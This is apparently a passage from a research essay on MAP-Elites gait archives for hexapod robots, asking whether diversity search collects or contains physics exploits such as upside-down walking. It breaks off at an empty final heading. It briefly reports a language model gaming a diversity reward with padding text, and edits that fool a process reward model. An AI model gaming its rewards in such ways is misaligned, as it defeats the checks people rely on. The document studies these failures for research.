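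Unlike some other studies, *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) describes no check for whether the robot has flipped over. It used the hexapod's 36-parameter controller to build archives of about 1,500 short movements, sorted by where the robot ended up after three seconds. Fitness depended on whether the robot finished facing along the curve it was supposed to follow. This penalizes a robot that stumbles sideways to the right spot, but a robot on its back also has a heading and could receive the maximum fitness.

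It is a little surprising that the article mentions no rule for flips, because the robot performed one movement after another without anyone setting it back on its feet. A single flip could have spoiled every movement after it. Perhaps flips were rare in three-second trials, or perhaps the code contains a check that the article doesn't mention, so the missing rule is weak evidence either way.

### Collisions, idling and impossible motors

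Cully and colleagues kept self-colliding poses out of their robot arm's archive because hundreds of such collisions wear out the gearboxes. When the arm hits itself, its motors keep pushing for a while before they detect that they are stuck. Excluding these poses also let the researchers send poses from the archive to the physical arm without simulating each one first.

However, the rule applies to the undamaged arm. If a joint sticks at 45 degrees, a pose that was safe may make the arm hit itself, and an excluded pose may become safe and useful. In two of the 14 kinds of damage that Cully and colleagues tested, the archive lacked the poses the arm needed, and the arm reached its target in only 60 and 80 percent of runs. They attribute this mainly to the descriptor, which recorded the gripper's final position but not the arm's shape. The exclusion rule might have contributed, but it cannot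 have kept many gripper positions out of the archive. The arm is 62 centimeters long, so if its base sits in the middle of the long side of the grid, it can reach at most about 12,300 of the 20,000 cells. The archives filled about 11,200 of those, or 91 percent.

Howard and colleagues also ended a trial when a robot's legs ran into each other. They didn't want a robot that did this, and they knew that their physics engine could miss such collisions, because it checks where the legs are at each time step and not the path between. Unfortunately, a rule that relies on the same checks has the same weakness. Their simulator ran at 30 steps per second. A straight leg 2.3 meters long, turning at the highest speed allowed for a joint, moves its tip by

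2.3 × 1.5 / 30 ≈ 0.115 meters

between steps, and the thinnest legs were only millimeters thick. One leg could therefore pass through another without ever overlapping it at the moment of a check. The rule catches slow collisions and may let through the fastest ones, which are the ones the engine handles worst.

A stated rule may not have been enforced, so it is also worth checking. Howard and colleagues set a maximum weight of 60 kilograms and rejected designs that broke it, yet the best tenth of designs in their three experiments averaged between 61.8 and 65.9 kilograms. The limit may have excluded the 10-kilogram payload; if it did not, some designs exceeded it without being rejected.

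Some filters do nothing to stop exploits and may even favor them. In *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (2023), a line follows each simulated creature across the terrain and ends the trial if it catches up. This saves computing time on creatures that don't move. But a creature that a physics bug throws forward easily escapes the line, which may catch a creature that crawls slowly without exploiting a bug.

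Limits on the controller act earlier, by keeping the search from trying certain movements. For their modular robots, Nordmoen and colleagues limited each joint to angles that the real module can reach, restricted how fast its cycle could run, and simulated 240 steps per second for accuracy. In the Euler formula, this keeps both ω and h small. (Their engine is not Sims's, but short steps and slow joints reduce errors in most simulators.) The limits also keep the search from finding a fast, light movement that the hardware might have managed with a different controller.

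Templier and colleagues unintentionally included a check of this type. To imitate the way young animals are strong for their weight, they began one version of their search with motors 50 percent stronger than normal and gradually reduced them to normal strength. After each change, they retested every gait and placed it in a new archive according to its new results. A gait that worked only with overpowered motors scored lower or lost its cell. Varying the friction or time step instead could expose gaits that depend on a particular value of either, but it would not expose an error that is present at every setting.

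Running every trial on a physical robot avoids simulator exploits. Mouret and Clune did this with a soft robot arm whose physics was too complicated to simulate well, which limited MAP-Elites to 640 trials. Lucky trials and measurement exploits remain possible on hardware, and the results can also depend on the quirks of one machine. Lehman and colleagues describe an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a physical chip, which worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at the temperature of the laboratory.

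### From anecdotes to rates

None of these researchers report how often their rules were triggered. They could have measured this with almost no extra work by logging how many trials ended in a flip or a self-collision. Without those counts, readers can tell only that the researchers thought a problem likely enough to guard against.

The same problem is worse for anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. They were choosing among surprises, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing surprising happened. They say badly specified goals are probably the most common source of surprise, which is an informed opinion that isn't based on a count.

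Other cases are never published. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually treat an exploit as a nuisance. They fix the bug, rerun the experiment, publish the clean result, and tell the story only at conferences. The lack of published exploits in gait archives is therefore what we would expect whether exploits are rare or are common but quietly removed.

Counting anecdotes would be an especially misleading way to compare MAP-Elites with other methods. A search for the best gait produces one winner, which somebody nearly always watches, but watching all 13,000 gaits in a hexapod archive for five seconds each would take 18 hours. People noticed the elbow walker because its cell was supposed to be empty. A gait that gained a few centimeters from a contact error, in an ordinary cell among thousands, would probably have gone unnoticed. On the other hand, an archive has unusual cells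 that attract attention, and what people find there makes a good anecdote.

One well-described case is enough to prove that physics exploits can happen. Sims, and Cheney and colleagues, provided such cases for evolved locomotion, but none exists yet for gait archives. Estimating how often exploits happen requires drawing gaits at random and examining them all, including the dull ones. If an observer watches 100 randomly chosen gaits and finds no exploit, the true share in the archive is below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. At five seconds per gait, this takes less than nine minutes, though it would miss any exploit too subtle to see.

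## Why filling every cell could select for loopholes, and why it could contain them

To enter a MAP-Elites archive, a new gait only has to land in an empty cell or beat the gait already there. Without counts of exploits in gait archives, this rule is the best guide to how common exploits are. It supports both an argument that archives collect exploits and an argument that archives limit the damage exploits do.

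### How an archive could collect loopholes

Experimenters choose the grid before they know which cells a walking robot can reach, so some cells may not fit any gait of the kind they had in mind. Anything that lands in such a cell is unintended, and no intended gait can replace it. The elbow-walking hexapod filled one of these cells, the one for "no foot contact". A search for only the fastest gait has no such cells to fill.

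Even where an intended gait exists, the search may not have found it yet, and a poor first arrival keeps the cell until something better turns up. Suppose that one in a thousand of the candidates landing in a cell is an intended gait good enough to replace an unintended occupant. After n candidates, the chance that the occupant is still there is

0.999^n.

This is about 8 percent after 2,560 candidates but 90 percent after 100. First arrivals should therefore remain most often in cells that mutated copies rarely reach.

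Checking each solution before it enters the archive can close this route. *EliteReplay* (2026) describes a quality-diversity search that collects varied solutions to questions from a language model. It pushes towards empty cells harder than MAP-Elites does, because it deliberately seeks approaches that no stored solution uses. But a solution enters the archive only if a verifier accepts it, even when its cell is empty. A gait archive could check posture in the same way, though this would stop only the faults that the check can detect.

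An archive also contains thousands of winners, while an ordinary search returns one. If each winner had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unintended, an archive of 13,000 gaits would contain 13 unintended ones on average, while about one ordinary search in a thousand would return one. Since the rate per gait is the same in both cases, only a higher share of unintended gaits would suggest that diversity pressure has an effect.

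Strange elites also become parents, so a trick that appears in one cell could reach distant cells over several generations if it keeps working along the way. The four long lineages that Mouret and Clune traced in their archive of neural networks all began with the same random ancestor. Those networks classified patterns, so the result shows how far lineages can spread, but not whether they carry exploits with them.

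Finally, a controller can reach a new cell by changing its descriptor without changing how it walks. For example, a hexapod might walk on five legs while the sixth carries no weight. If mutations make the idle foot tap the ground for different fractions of the time, the same five-legged walk can fill five cells. With two idle feet, it could fill 25. These gaits would raise coverage but add little variety in how the robot walks.

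*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a similar loophole in a language model rewarded for correct final answers and for diversity. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random text, which raised its diversity score. When the researchers weighted that score by how closely the response matched the question, the model switched to random text that looked relevant. A controller that taps a foot for no reason can get a place in a MAP-Elites archive in much the same way, although MAP-Elites has no diversity score to inflate.

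### How the grid could contain them

In an ordinary evolutionary search, a high-scoring exploit competes with every other solution, and its descendants can take over the population. Mouret and Clune saw a related problem in MOLE, their earlier algorithm, which also searched for good solutions of many types. MOLE ranked all solutions together by performance, so a few high scorers dominated, and the algorithm could overlook an improvement in a weaker region.

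In MAP-Elites, an exploit can displace only the occupant of its own cell. If the exploit works in no other cell, the archive loses at most one intended gait, however high the exploit scores.

Uniform parent selection also slows the spread of an exploit. In an archive of 13,000 gaits, one exploiting elite is chosen as a parent about once in 13,000 selections, whatever its score. Over 40 million evaluations, that still produces about 3,100 offspring. With the hexapod's mutation settings, roughly 17 percent of these would be exact copies, leaving more than 2,500 altered ones.

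Whether the exploit spreads depends on how often an altered copy still works and wins another cell. Call the chance that any one offspring does so s. With N filled cells and T evaluations, and starting from one exploiting cell, a rough estimate is

number of exploiting cells ≈ e^(s × T / N).

For T = 40 million and N = 13,000, T/N is about 3,077. The values of s below are invented.

| Chance that an offspring carries the exploit into another cell (s) | Exploiting cells at the end of the run |
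|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22 |
| 3 in 1,000 | about 10,000 |

The last figure is too high, because the formula ignores intended gaits that later replace the exploit in some cells and assumes the exploit always has new cells to fill. Still, the table shows that uniform selection contains an exploit only if the exploit rarely works in other cells. A flipped gait that needs all six feet in the air will probably stay in its corner of the archive. If an error in ground contact helps almost any gait, gaits that exploit it could spread through most of the archive.

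An exploit that appears early has more chances to spread because it competes with fewer potential parents. This advantage doesn't last long. In the archives of Cully and colleagues, about 10,700 cells were already full after one million evaluations.

Another argument for containment is that MAP-Elites divides its evaluations among many cells. Forty million evaluations over 15,625 cells average 2,560 per cell, whereas a search for one fast gait can use all forty million to pursue that goal. This should make it harder for MAP-Elites to find exploits that need long fine-tuning, such as a twitch at the right frequency.

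However, the average understates how much optimization each cell gets. A copy that moves to a new cell inherits improvements its ancestors made in other cells. Mouret and Clune cite a later experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than a separate search for that cell did. Exploits can benefit from this shared progress as much as intended gaits can. Some exploits need no fine-tuning, so a single lucky mutation could produce them under either kind of search.

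### An example with five contact levels

Suppose an archive sorts gaits only by average foot contact, which it divides into five levels. The table gives the best distance, in meters, that each kind of gait can reach at each level. All the numbers are invented, and the last two rows assume that both searches find the best gaits available.

| Foot contact | Best intended gait | Case A: flipped gait | Case B: strong bug | Case C: weak bug | Case D: strong bug, one level |
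|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | none |
| 25% | 0.6 | none | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 | none | 3.0 | 1.0 | none |
| 75% | 1.5 | none | 3.0 | 1.0 | none |
| 100% | 0.3 | none | 3.0 | 1.0 | none |
| Result of single-objective search | | intended gait, 1.5 | bug, 3.0 | intended gait, 1.5 | bug, 3.0 |
| Unintended elites in the archive | | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |

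In case A, a flipped gait is possible only at 0 percent contact. A search for distance alone returns the intended 1.5-meter walk, and the archive holds the same walk plus one unintended gait. Diversity pressure produces the unintended gait but does not harm the other four gaits.

In case B, a physics bug makes the robot fast at any contact level. Single-objective search returns a gait that exploits the bug, and the MAP-Elites archive fills with such gaits. Removing diversity pressure would not help, because the error is in the simulator.

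Something like case B happened in image recognition. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), researchers evolved images that meant nothing to people but neural networks labeled with high confidence. They used MAP-Elites to evolve images for many labels at once. The paper reports that evolving images for one label at a time gave the same results, but it does not show the data.

Case C is the worst for archives. The bug moves the robot less far than good walking does, so a search for distance alone never returns it. But it beats the poor intended gaits at 25 and 100 percent contact, and no intended gait competes with it at 0 percent. It therefore takes three of the five cells, and an experimenter who checked only the fastest gait would miss it.

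The archive does better than single-objective search in case D, where a strong bug works only at 25 percent contact. Single-objective search returns only a gait that exploits the bug. In the archive, that gait fills one cell, and the intended gaits at 50, 75 and 100 percent contact are kept.

The general condition follows from the replacement rule. Let H_c be the best score an intended gait can reach in cell c, and U_c the best score an unintended gait can reach there. If the search is thorough, an unintended gait holds cell c when

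U_c > H_c,

or when an unintended gait can reach the cell and no intended one can. Single-objective search returns an unintended gait only when the largest U_c anywhere exceeds the largest H_c anywhere.

If an unintended gait has the highest score overall, it also has the highest score in its own cell. A thorough MAP-Elites search will therefore store every exploit that a thorough single-objective search would return. It can also store exploits that the single-objective search would not return, as cases A and C show. So diversity pressure can make an archive more likely to contain at least one unintended gait, even when most of its gaits are sound.

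Real searches are not thorough, so H_c and U_c become the best scores found so far. An exploit that is easy to find can then occupy a cell even if an intended gait would be faster, because that gait takes longer to find.

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, compared how many kinds of exploit different searches find with the same budget. They looked for edits that made a correct mathematical solution wrong but raised its score from a model that grades reasoning steps. MAP-Elites found exploits in 40 percent of the 25 cells, and a search for the single worst exploit found them in 12 percent. Random edits and an exhaustive sweep of the grid each found them in 48 percent.

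In that experiment, searching broadly found more kinds of exploit, but breeding from elites gave no advantage. The grid was small enough to check exhaustively, and exploits were the goal of the search, so the result is weak evidence of how often an exploit would beat an intended gait in a search for good walking.

### How a descriptor can hide posture

The condition compares gaits within a cell, so it matters which gaits the descriptor puts together. The orientation descriptor that Cully and colleagues tested uses pitch, roll and yaw, which measure tilt forward or back, tilt to the side, and heading. For each angle, it records two shares of the trial. For roll, these are

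positive share = (readings with roll above 0.005π) / K

negative share = (readings with roll below −0.005π) / K,

where K is the number of readings, about 334 in five seconds, and 0.005π radians is 0.9 degrees.

The next table gives the two roll coordinates for five robots. These values are inferred from the formula rather than reported, and they assume that the simulator gives roll as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees.

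| Robot | Roll | Positive share | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright and level | within 0.9° of 0° | 0 | 0 |
| Upright, leaning slightly | steady at 2° | 1 | 0 |
| Almost flat on its back | steady at 170° | 1 | 0 |
| Upright, rocking from side to side | 10° either way from 0° | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| On its back, rocking from side to side | 10° either way from 180° | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

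The leaning robot and the robot almost flat on its back get identical roll coordinates. The two rocking robots also get identical roll coordinates after rounding to the nearest of the five levels, because an angle that passes 180 degrees jumps to −180. Each pair shares a cell if its pitch and yaw coordinates also match.

The descriptor identifies some upright robots. If the program rounds to the nearest level, a gait with both roll coordinates at level 0 must have spent at least 75 percent of the trial within 0.9 degrees of zero roll. A robot on its back cannot have a roll near zero, so this robot was not on its back during that time. But no combination of roll coordinates proves that a robot was upside down.

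Most cells in this grid can't hold any gait, intended or not. An angle cannot be positive and negative at once, so its two shares add up to at most 1. With five levels per share and the same rounding, this leaves 15 of the 25 possible pairs for each angle, and 15³ = 3,375 of the 15,625 cells. No exploit can fill the other 78 percent. The risk comes from cells that only an unintended gait can reach, so the number of empty cells is a poor measure of it.

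An upside-down gait is harder to spot in this archive than in the corner cell of the duty-factor archive, because a fast one can survive in an ordinary-looking cell.

Cully and colleagues also tested a descriptor that records how much energy each leg uses. This comes closer to measuring leg use, because a robot walking on its elbows still has to drive its legs. But it would not reveal posture, since an upright gait would land in the same cell as an elbow-walking gait if each leg used the same energy in both.

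Adding a coordinate for the share of time the robot spends upside down would make posture visible, but it would also create cells that only upside-down robots can fill, and MAP-Elites would search for the fastest gait in each. An experimenter who wants no such gaits should instead use the measurement as a condition for entering the archive. An experimenter who wants every possible fallback gait in case the robot is damaged might prefer the extra coordinate.

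### Predictions

If diversity pressure is the main cause of unintended gaits, most of them should be in cells where intended gaits are impossible or slow. For the hexapod, those are cells with little foot contact and cells that mutation seldom reaches. The unintended gaits should be slow compared with the fastest elites, as in cases A and C, and a search for speed alone should rarely find them. Adding a descriptor dimension should produce more of them if it creates cells that no intended gait can fill.

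If the main cause is a loophole that any search would find, unintended gaits should be among the fastest elites and, as in case B, spread over many cells with different amounts of foot contact. Searches without diversity pressure should find the same loophole, and correcting the physics or scoring should lower the top speed of both kinds of search.

Some evidence points to the second explanation for upside-down walking. The reinforcement learning algorithm that Brych and Cully tested often flipped the hexapod without any diversity pressure. They call the flipped gait an easily found local optimum, meaning that small changes do not improve it although better gaits exist elsewhere. The five-level example assumes a thorough search, but in practice a search for a single gait can get stuck on an unintended one even when an intended gait would be faster.

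A fair test also has to distinguish producing more exploits from reporting more of them. In their comparison of algorithms, Mouret and Clune built an archive for an ordinary evolutionary search by recording every solution it tried and afterwards keeping the best one in each cell. A study of gaits could do the same and compare the share of unintended ones in the cells that both methods filled. Similar shares would suggest that MAP-Elites mostly reveals exploits that an ordinary search also finds but does not report. A higher share for MAP-Elites, with the same number of evaluations, would suggest that breeding from strange elites produces more exploits.

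## Simulated comparisons with random search and reinforcement learning

The most direct way to test whether diversity pressure produces unintended gaits is to remove the pressure and keep the robot the same. Two experiments on simulated hexapods come close to this. Cully and colleagues replaced MAP-Elites with random sampling, and Brych and Cully replaced it with reinforcement learning. Their results bear on the predictions about where unintended gaits should appear, although neither team set out to count them.

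### Random sampling

In random sampling, every controller gets 36 random numbers and has no parent. Cully and colleagues sorted these controllers into the usual duty-factor archive and kept the fastest in each cell, as MAP-Elites does. But the stored gaits did not influence later controllers, so nothing pushed the search towards new types of gait. The researchers ran each method eight times on the same simulated robot, with 20 million trials per run. The table gives the medians.

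| | MAP-Elites | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled after 1 million trials | 10,670 (68%) | 5,928 (38%) |
| Cells filled after 20 million trials | 12,968 (83%) | 8,624 (55%) |
| Average speed of the elites | 0.22 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Speed of the fastest elite | 0.40 m/s | 0.21 m/s |

Random leg movements produce thousands of different contact patterns and fill more than half of the archive without any diversity pressure. A strange gait in a MAP-Elites archive is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the pressure to fill cells produced it.

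The grid has only 15,625 cells, so two archives of these sizes must have at least

12,968 + 8,624 − 15,625 = 5,967

filled cells in common. That leaves between 4,344 and 7,001 cells that MAP-Elites fills in a typical run and random sampling does not. If diversity pressure creates unintended gaits by reaching unusual cells, these are the ones to inspect first.

MAP-Elites gains its lead in coverage early. Between 1 million and 20 million trials, it filled another 2,298 cells, slightly fewer than the 2,696 that random sampling added. Only about one MAP-Elites trial in 8,300 filled an empty cell during that period. The rule that admits any gait to an empty cell therefore applies mostly in the first twentieth of the run. After that, the search mostly replaces slow gaits with faster ones, so an unintended gait admitted early stays in the archive only until a faster one is found for its cell.

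The difference in speed is larger than the difference in coverage. The average elite from random sampling travels 30 centimeters in five seconds, about as far as a damaged robot using the hand-designed gait. The fastest elite from random sampling is a little slower than the average MAP-Elites elite. Random sampling could easily fill a cell with a robot that lies on its back and waves its legs, but walking well in that position more likely takes many generations of improvement.

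Random sampling removes inheritance and selection for speed along with diversity pressure. The experiment can therefore show what happens without any of the three, but it can't isolate what diversity pressure adds to an ordinary evolutionary search.

Cully and colleagues do not report which method reached the cell for 0 percent foot contact, where the elbow walker was found, though this would be useful to know. If a share p of random controllers lands in a cell, the chance that a run of 20 million misses it is

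(1 − p)^20,000,000.

If random sampling filled the corner cell in all eight runs, then controllers that keep all six feet off the ground are easy to find, and only the robot's ability to walk that way needs explaining. If it missed the cell in all eight runs, a total of 160 million trials, then fewer than about 1 in 53 million random controllers belong in that cell, with 95 percent confidence. Finding the elbow walker would then depend on how MAP-Elites builds on earlier gaits.

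The same article includes two searches for speed alone on a simulated hexapod with a missing leg. Both adjusted the 36 numbers directly. One used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next trial. The other estimated which small changes would increase speed and made them. After 150 trials, their median speeds were 0.08 and 0.06 meters per second. Since 150 trials are far too few to search 36 dimensions, we can't tell from these runs whether a longer search for speed would have flipped the robot.

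### Reinforcement learning

Brych and Cully gave the single-objective search a much larger budget. They compared MAP-Elites with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains one controller. PPO tries slightly random movements and makes those that earn more reward than expected more likely. It limits how much each update can change the controller, so that one misleading batch of trials does not ruin it.

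The task was again to walk as far as possible in one direction in five seconds. Both algorithms adjusted the weights of small neural networks that controlled the same simulated hexapod. In the open-loop experiment, the network received only the time within a one-second cycle and returned target angles for all 18 motors, so it could tilt the lower legs, which the 2015 controller kept vertical. In the closed-loop experiment, the network received the current angles of the 18 joints and returned the next target angles.

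Reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, so a badly tuned learner would make the comparison unfair. For the open-loop experiment, Brych and Cully tried 370 combinations of settings for PPO, with four runs each, and 220 for MAP-Elites, with three runs each. They then gave the best four combinations for each algorithm 20 longer runs and reported the best one. For the closed-loop experiment, they tried 50 combinations for each algorithm.

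| | Simulated trials per long run | MAP-Elites, median best distance | PPO, median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loop | about 770,000 | 3 m | 1.5 m |
| Closed loop | about 4.8 million | 6.9 m | 6.6 m |

(The trial counts come from dividing the reported 255 million and 1.6 billion simulation frames by 333 frames per trial.)

The upside-down gait mentioned earlier comes from the open-loop experiment, where PPO, which had no reward for diversity, "quite often" settled on flipping the robot onto its back. For MAP-Elites, Brych and Cully give the example of a gait they named "aspiring bipedal", which suggests a robot rearing up towards two legs. With its pressure for diversity, MAP-Elites found gaits that went twice as far as the upside-down one.

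This fits the argument that an archive confines exploits. PPO constantly alters a single controller, and Brych and Cully suggest that it may have trouble reversing a bad change. Once the robot walks on its back, small changes that would turn it upright again probably make it slower at first. In MAP-Elites, a flipped gait usually has less foot contact than an upright one, so it competes in a different cell. Upright gaits can therefore keep improving even when a flipped gait is faster.

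The median PPO controller covered only half the distance of the best MAP-Elites gait, so a thorough search for distance would have abandoned it.

### How much the PPO result shows

The evidence is limited because "quite often" is not a count. If the robot had flipped in 5 of the 20 long runs, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent. The remark may also cover more than those 20 runs, since there were many shorter tuning runs, some of which used poor settings.

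The algorithms also differ in more than diversity pressure. PPO learns from a reward at every frame, while MAP-Elites sees only the total distance. PPO also discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per frame, so progress made 1.5 seconds from now counts for

0.99^100 ≈ 37 percent

of the same progress made immediately. Progress at the end of the trial, seen from the start, counts for about 3.5 percent. PPO therefore favors movements that pay off within a second or two, and toppling forward might be one of them. MAP-Elites values every centimeter equally, whenever the robot covers it. Removing diversity pressure from MAP-Elites would not turn it into PPO, so the flips could come from the discounting, from the way PPO explores, or from the lack of an archive.

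The closed-loop experiment makes it less likely that the lack of diversity pressure is the whole explanation. PPO still had no reward for diversity in this experiment, but its gaits changed completely. Brych and Cully describe them as very fast, give a "gallop" as the example, and do not mention flipping. The network could not have learned to keep the robot off its back by sensing its posture, because joint angles do not show which way up the body is. Perhaps fast upright gaits were easier to find with this controller. The type of controller seems to matter at least as much as the type of search.

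We also don't know what was in the rest of the MAP-Elites archive. Comparing PPO's only controller with the fastest of thousands of elites is the right way to compare speed, but it gives little information about how many elites were upside down. The archives had four levels of ground contact per leg, or 4^6 = 4,096 cells, and the caption to one closed-loop archive mentions 4,096 individuals. If that number is exact, every cell was full, including the one with the least contact for all six legs. If the four levels are equal quarters, a gait in that cell has fewer than 1.5 feet on the ground on average. In 756 of the cells, or 18 percent, the average must be below three feet. Some of those gaits may hop or rear up, but it would be surprising if none were upside down.

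With closed-loop control, the simulated robot covered 6.6 to 6.9 meters in five seconds. That is 1.3 to 1.4 meters per second, about four times as fast as the undamaged physical hexapod of 2015 with its archived gaits. Some increase is plausible because the new controllers could adjust the legs every 15 milliseconds and were not tied to one swing per second. But such a large increase could also come from unrealistically favorable simulated motors or ground contact. Brych and Cully left physical tests to future work. If the speed does depend on a simulator error, PPO and MAP-Elites benefited from it almost equally, as we would expect if any search could find it.

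### Newer cases and the rule against falling

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about unexpected behavior in machine learning, as a sequel to the 2020 collection that includes the elbow walker. One anecdote concerns PPGA, a quality-diversity method that uses PPO to improve its solutions. After researchers removed the rule that ends a trial when a simulated humanoid falls, PPGA found a gait in which the humanoid moved along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues compare this gait with the hexapod's and argue that reinforcement learning and evolution find similar exploits.

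The humanoid is a second case, with a very different body, in which a quality-diversity search found a way to travel almost without using the feet. But removing the fall rule made this gait possible. Showing that diversity pressure also contributed would require training the same humanoid with ordinary PPO and no fall rule. Brych and Cully's results suggest that it might well end up on the floor too.

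*LoComposition* (2026) used single-objective learning to train a four-legged robot to cross rough terrain, then removed the constraints that keep its movements within hardware limits. The resulting controller still made progress across the terrain, but it exploited the simulated dynamics with motions unsuitable for the real robot. Here too, changing the constraints was enough to change the gait, without an archive to reward variety.

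Many current set-ups prevent such gaits. *Multi-Task Optimization over Networks of Tasks* (2026) optimizes gaits, each defined by 36 numbers, for simulated hexapods with different bodies. The simulation stops if roll, pitch or yaw exceeds π/8 radians (22.5 degrees), and the score is the forward distance covered before the stop. A robot that topples forward may still score a few centimeters, but it cannot then walk on its back. Comparing search methods under this rule would not show how often each one flips the robot.

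### Encodings

The gaits in an archive depend on the encoding as well as the search method. The encoding is the rule for producing movements from the numbers that the search mutates. The 2015 hexapod used a direct encoding, in which each number controls one property of one part of a leg. In a generative encoding, one number can affect many parts. For example, a small network may take a joint's position on the body and return that joint's settings, so a single mutation to the network can change all six legs in a coordinated way.

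Tarapore and Mouret (2014), in *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings*, compared five encodings on a simulated hexapod without using a MAP-Elites archive. They measured what mutations do to a gait. If F is the parent's fitness and F′ the mutated copy's, the first measure is

f_1 = (F′ − F) / F.

If a parent walks 1 meter and its copy walks 0.8 meters, f_1 = −0.2. The second measure, f_2, compares their ground contact patterns. It ranges from 0 (one pattern fully predicts the other) to 1 (the patterns are unrelated).

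A copy with f_1 near 0 and a high f_2 is as fast as its parent but uses its feet differently, so it has a good chance of winning a new cell. This is how a gait spreads through an archive, whether it is a sound walk or an exploit. The earlier estimate of how far an exploit spreads depended on s, the chance that an offspring carries it into another cell. These measurements suggest that s depends on the encoding as well as on the exploit. (They would not work for the elbow walker itself. If no foot touches the ground before or after the mutation, both contact patterns consist entirely of zeros, and the formula for f_2 divides zero by zero.)

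Tarapore, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *How do different encodings influence the performance of the MAP-Elites algorithm?*, then tested several encodings in MAP-Elites, which had previously used only direct ones. The choice of encoding critically affected the quality of the archives. They think the likely reason is locality, the chance that a single mutation produces behavior similar to the parent's. High locality should keep an exploit's mutated copies near its original cell, while low locality gives them more chances to reach distant cells but also more chances to stop working.

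In 2025, Pouroullis, Blore and colleagues at the University of Cape Town repeated this kind of comparison on a larger scale in *Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot*. They ran each combination of five controller types and four archive sizes 20 times, with 40 million trials per run, which produced 400 archives. The table gives their average QD-scores, which here lie between 0 and 1.

| Controller | 5,000 cells | 10,000 cells | 20,000 cells | 40,000 cells |
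|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset foot paths | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Coupled oscillators | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Pattern generators triggered by foot contact | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Neural network, direct encoding | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Neural network, generative encoding | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Changing the controller shifts the score by up to 0.80, while changing the archive size shifts it by at most 0.16. A comparison of MAP-Elites with another search method could therefore be misleading if the two used different controllers.

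A controller can also rule out an unintended gait directly. In the third row, each leg runs through one cycle of movement and starts the next when its foot touches the ground. If the robot turned over, its feet would stay in the air and never trigger another cycle, so its legs would probably stop after the first. This controller is therefore unlikely to produce a lasting elbow walk, however strongly the search rewards new types of gait. Pouroullis and colleagues also delayed each leg's first trigger by a different amount to avoid hopping gaits, and limited the cycles to one per second to protect the motors.

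### Archive size

The number of cells roughly sets the diversity pressure. With one cell, MAP-Elites searches only for the fastest gait, and each added cell protects another type of gait from competition with the rest. If diversity pressure produces unintended gaits, their share should rise with the number of cells.

Mailer, Nitschke and Raw (2021) used the preset-foot-path controller to compare archives of 20,000 and 40,000 cells in *Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot*. They made 20 archives of each size and ran 40 million trials per archive, an average of 2,000 trials per cell in the smaller archives and 1,000 in the larger ones. Both sizes filled about 90 percent of their cells. The smaller archives contained faster gaits, the fastest of which reached the controller's maximum of 0.5 meters per second. They attribute this to stronger pressure for performance when there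 are fewer cells.

After simulated damage, the smaller archives also gave faster replacement gaits for three of the four types of leg failure. When two adjacent legs failed, the larger archives needed fewer trials to find a gait of similar speed. A larger archive may therefore be preferable when the damage is severe, despite its slower gaits.

These archives can't show whether the share of upside-down gaits rises with size, because the scoring suppresses them. A trial ended with a score of zero if the body touched the ground, two legs collided, or a leg reached a position the controller could not handle. In the published algorithm, a gait that scores zero can still enter an empty cell, but any gait that moves forward without breaking a rule will replace it. An upside-down walker would avoid the penalty only if its body never touched the ground, even while turning over.

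The controller also makes unusual gaits less necessary for filling the archive. It has a setting for each leg's duty factor, so the search can reach many cells by changing the quantity that the descriptor measures. The 2015 controller had a related setting, the share of each cycle that a joint spends in its upper position. But it did not plan the paths of the feet, so their contact with the ground depended more on how the whole robot moved. Coverage of 90 percent in Cape Town and 83 percent in 2015 therefore does not mean the two searches found similar amounts of variety.

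### Descriptor choice

Cully and colleagues tested the choice of descriptor in the same way, comparing the duty factor with ten other descriptors and with random combinations of their dimensions. They made eight archives for each of the 11 chosen descriptors and 20 for the random combinations, 108 in all, with 3 million trials per archive. They then removed one leg at a time from the simulated robot and measured how well it recovered.

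| Descriptor | Median speed after 17 trials | Median speed after 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Duty factor | 0.241 m/s | 0.277 m/s |
| Deviation from a steady straight path | 0.241 m/s | 0.287 m/s |
| Total force of each leg on the ground | 0.237 m/s | 0.299 m/s |
| Relative force of each leg on the ground | 0.204 m/s | 0.266 m/s |
| Six dimensions chosen at random | 0.232 m/s | 0.274 m/s |

Even with a random descriptor, the robot was only 4 percent slower after 17 trials. This is good news for anyone who needs a fallback gait, but it also shows that recovery speed is a poor guide to an archive's contents, because archives that support similar recoveries can hold very different numbers of strange gaits.

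The deviation descriptor, for instance, has only three dimensions, one of which is the range of heights the body's center passes through. A robot that turns over probably has to lift its body and drop it again, which should place it in a cell for large vertical movement. A hopping robot could be placed in the same cell, so an elbow walker would have to compete with upright gaits, whereas the duty-factor archive has a corner for it that upright gaits cannot reach.

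Cully and colleagues, Mailer and colleagues, and Pouroullis and colleagues report measures such as speed, coverage and recovery, but they do not classify the elites by posture, so we cannot tell from their results how many gaits were upside down. The 108 archives would have been especially useful for this count because the robot and the fitness function stayed the same while the descriptor changed.

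### The missing experiment

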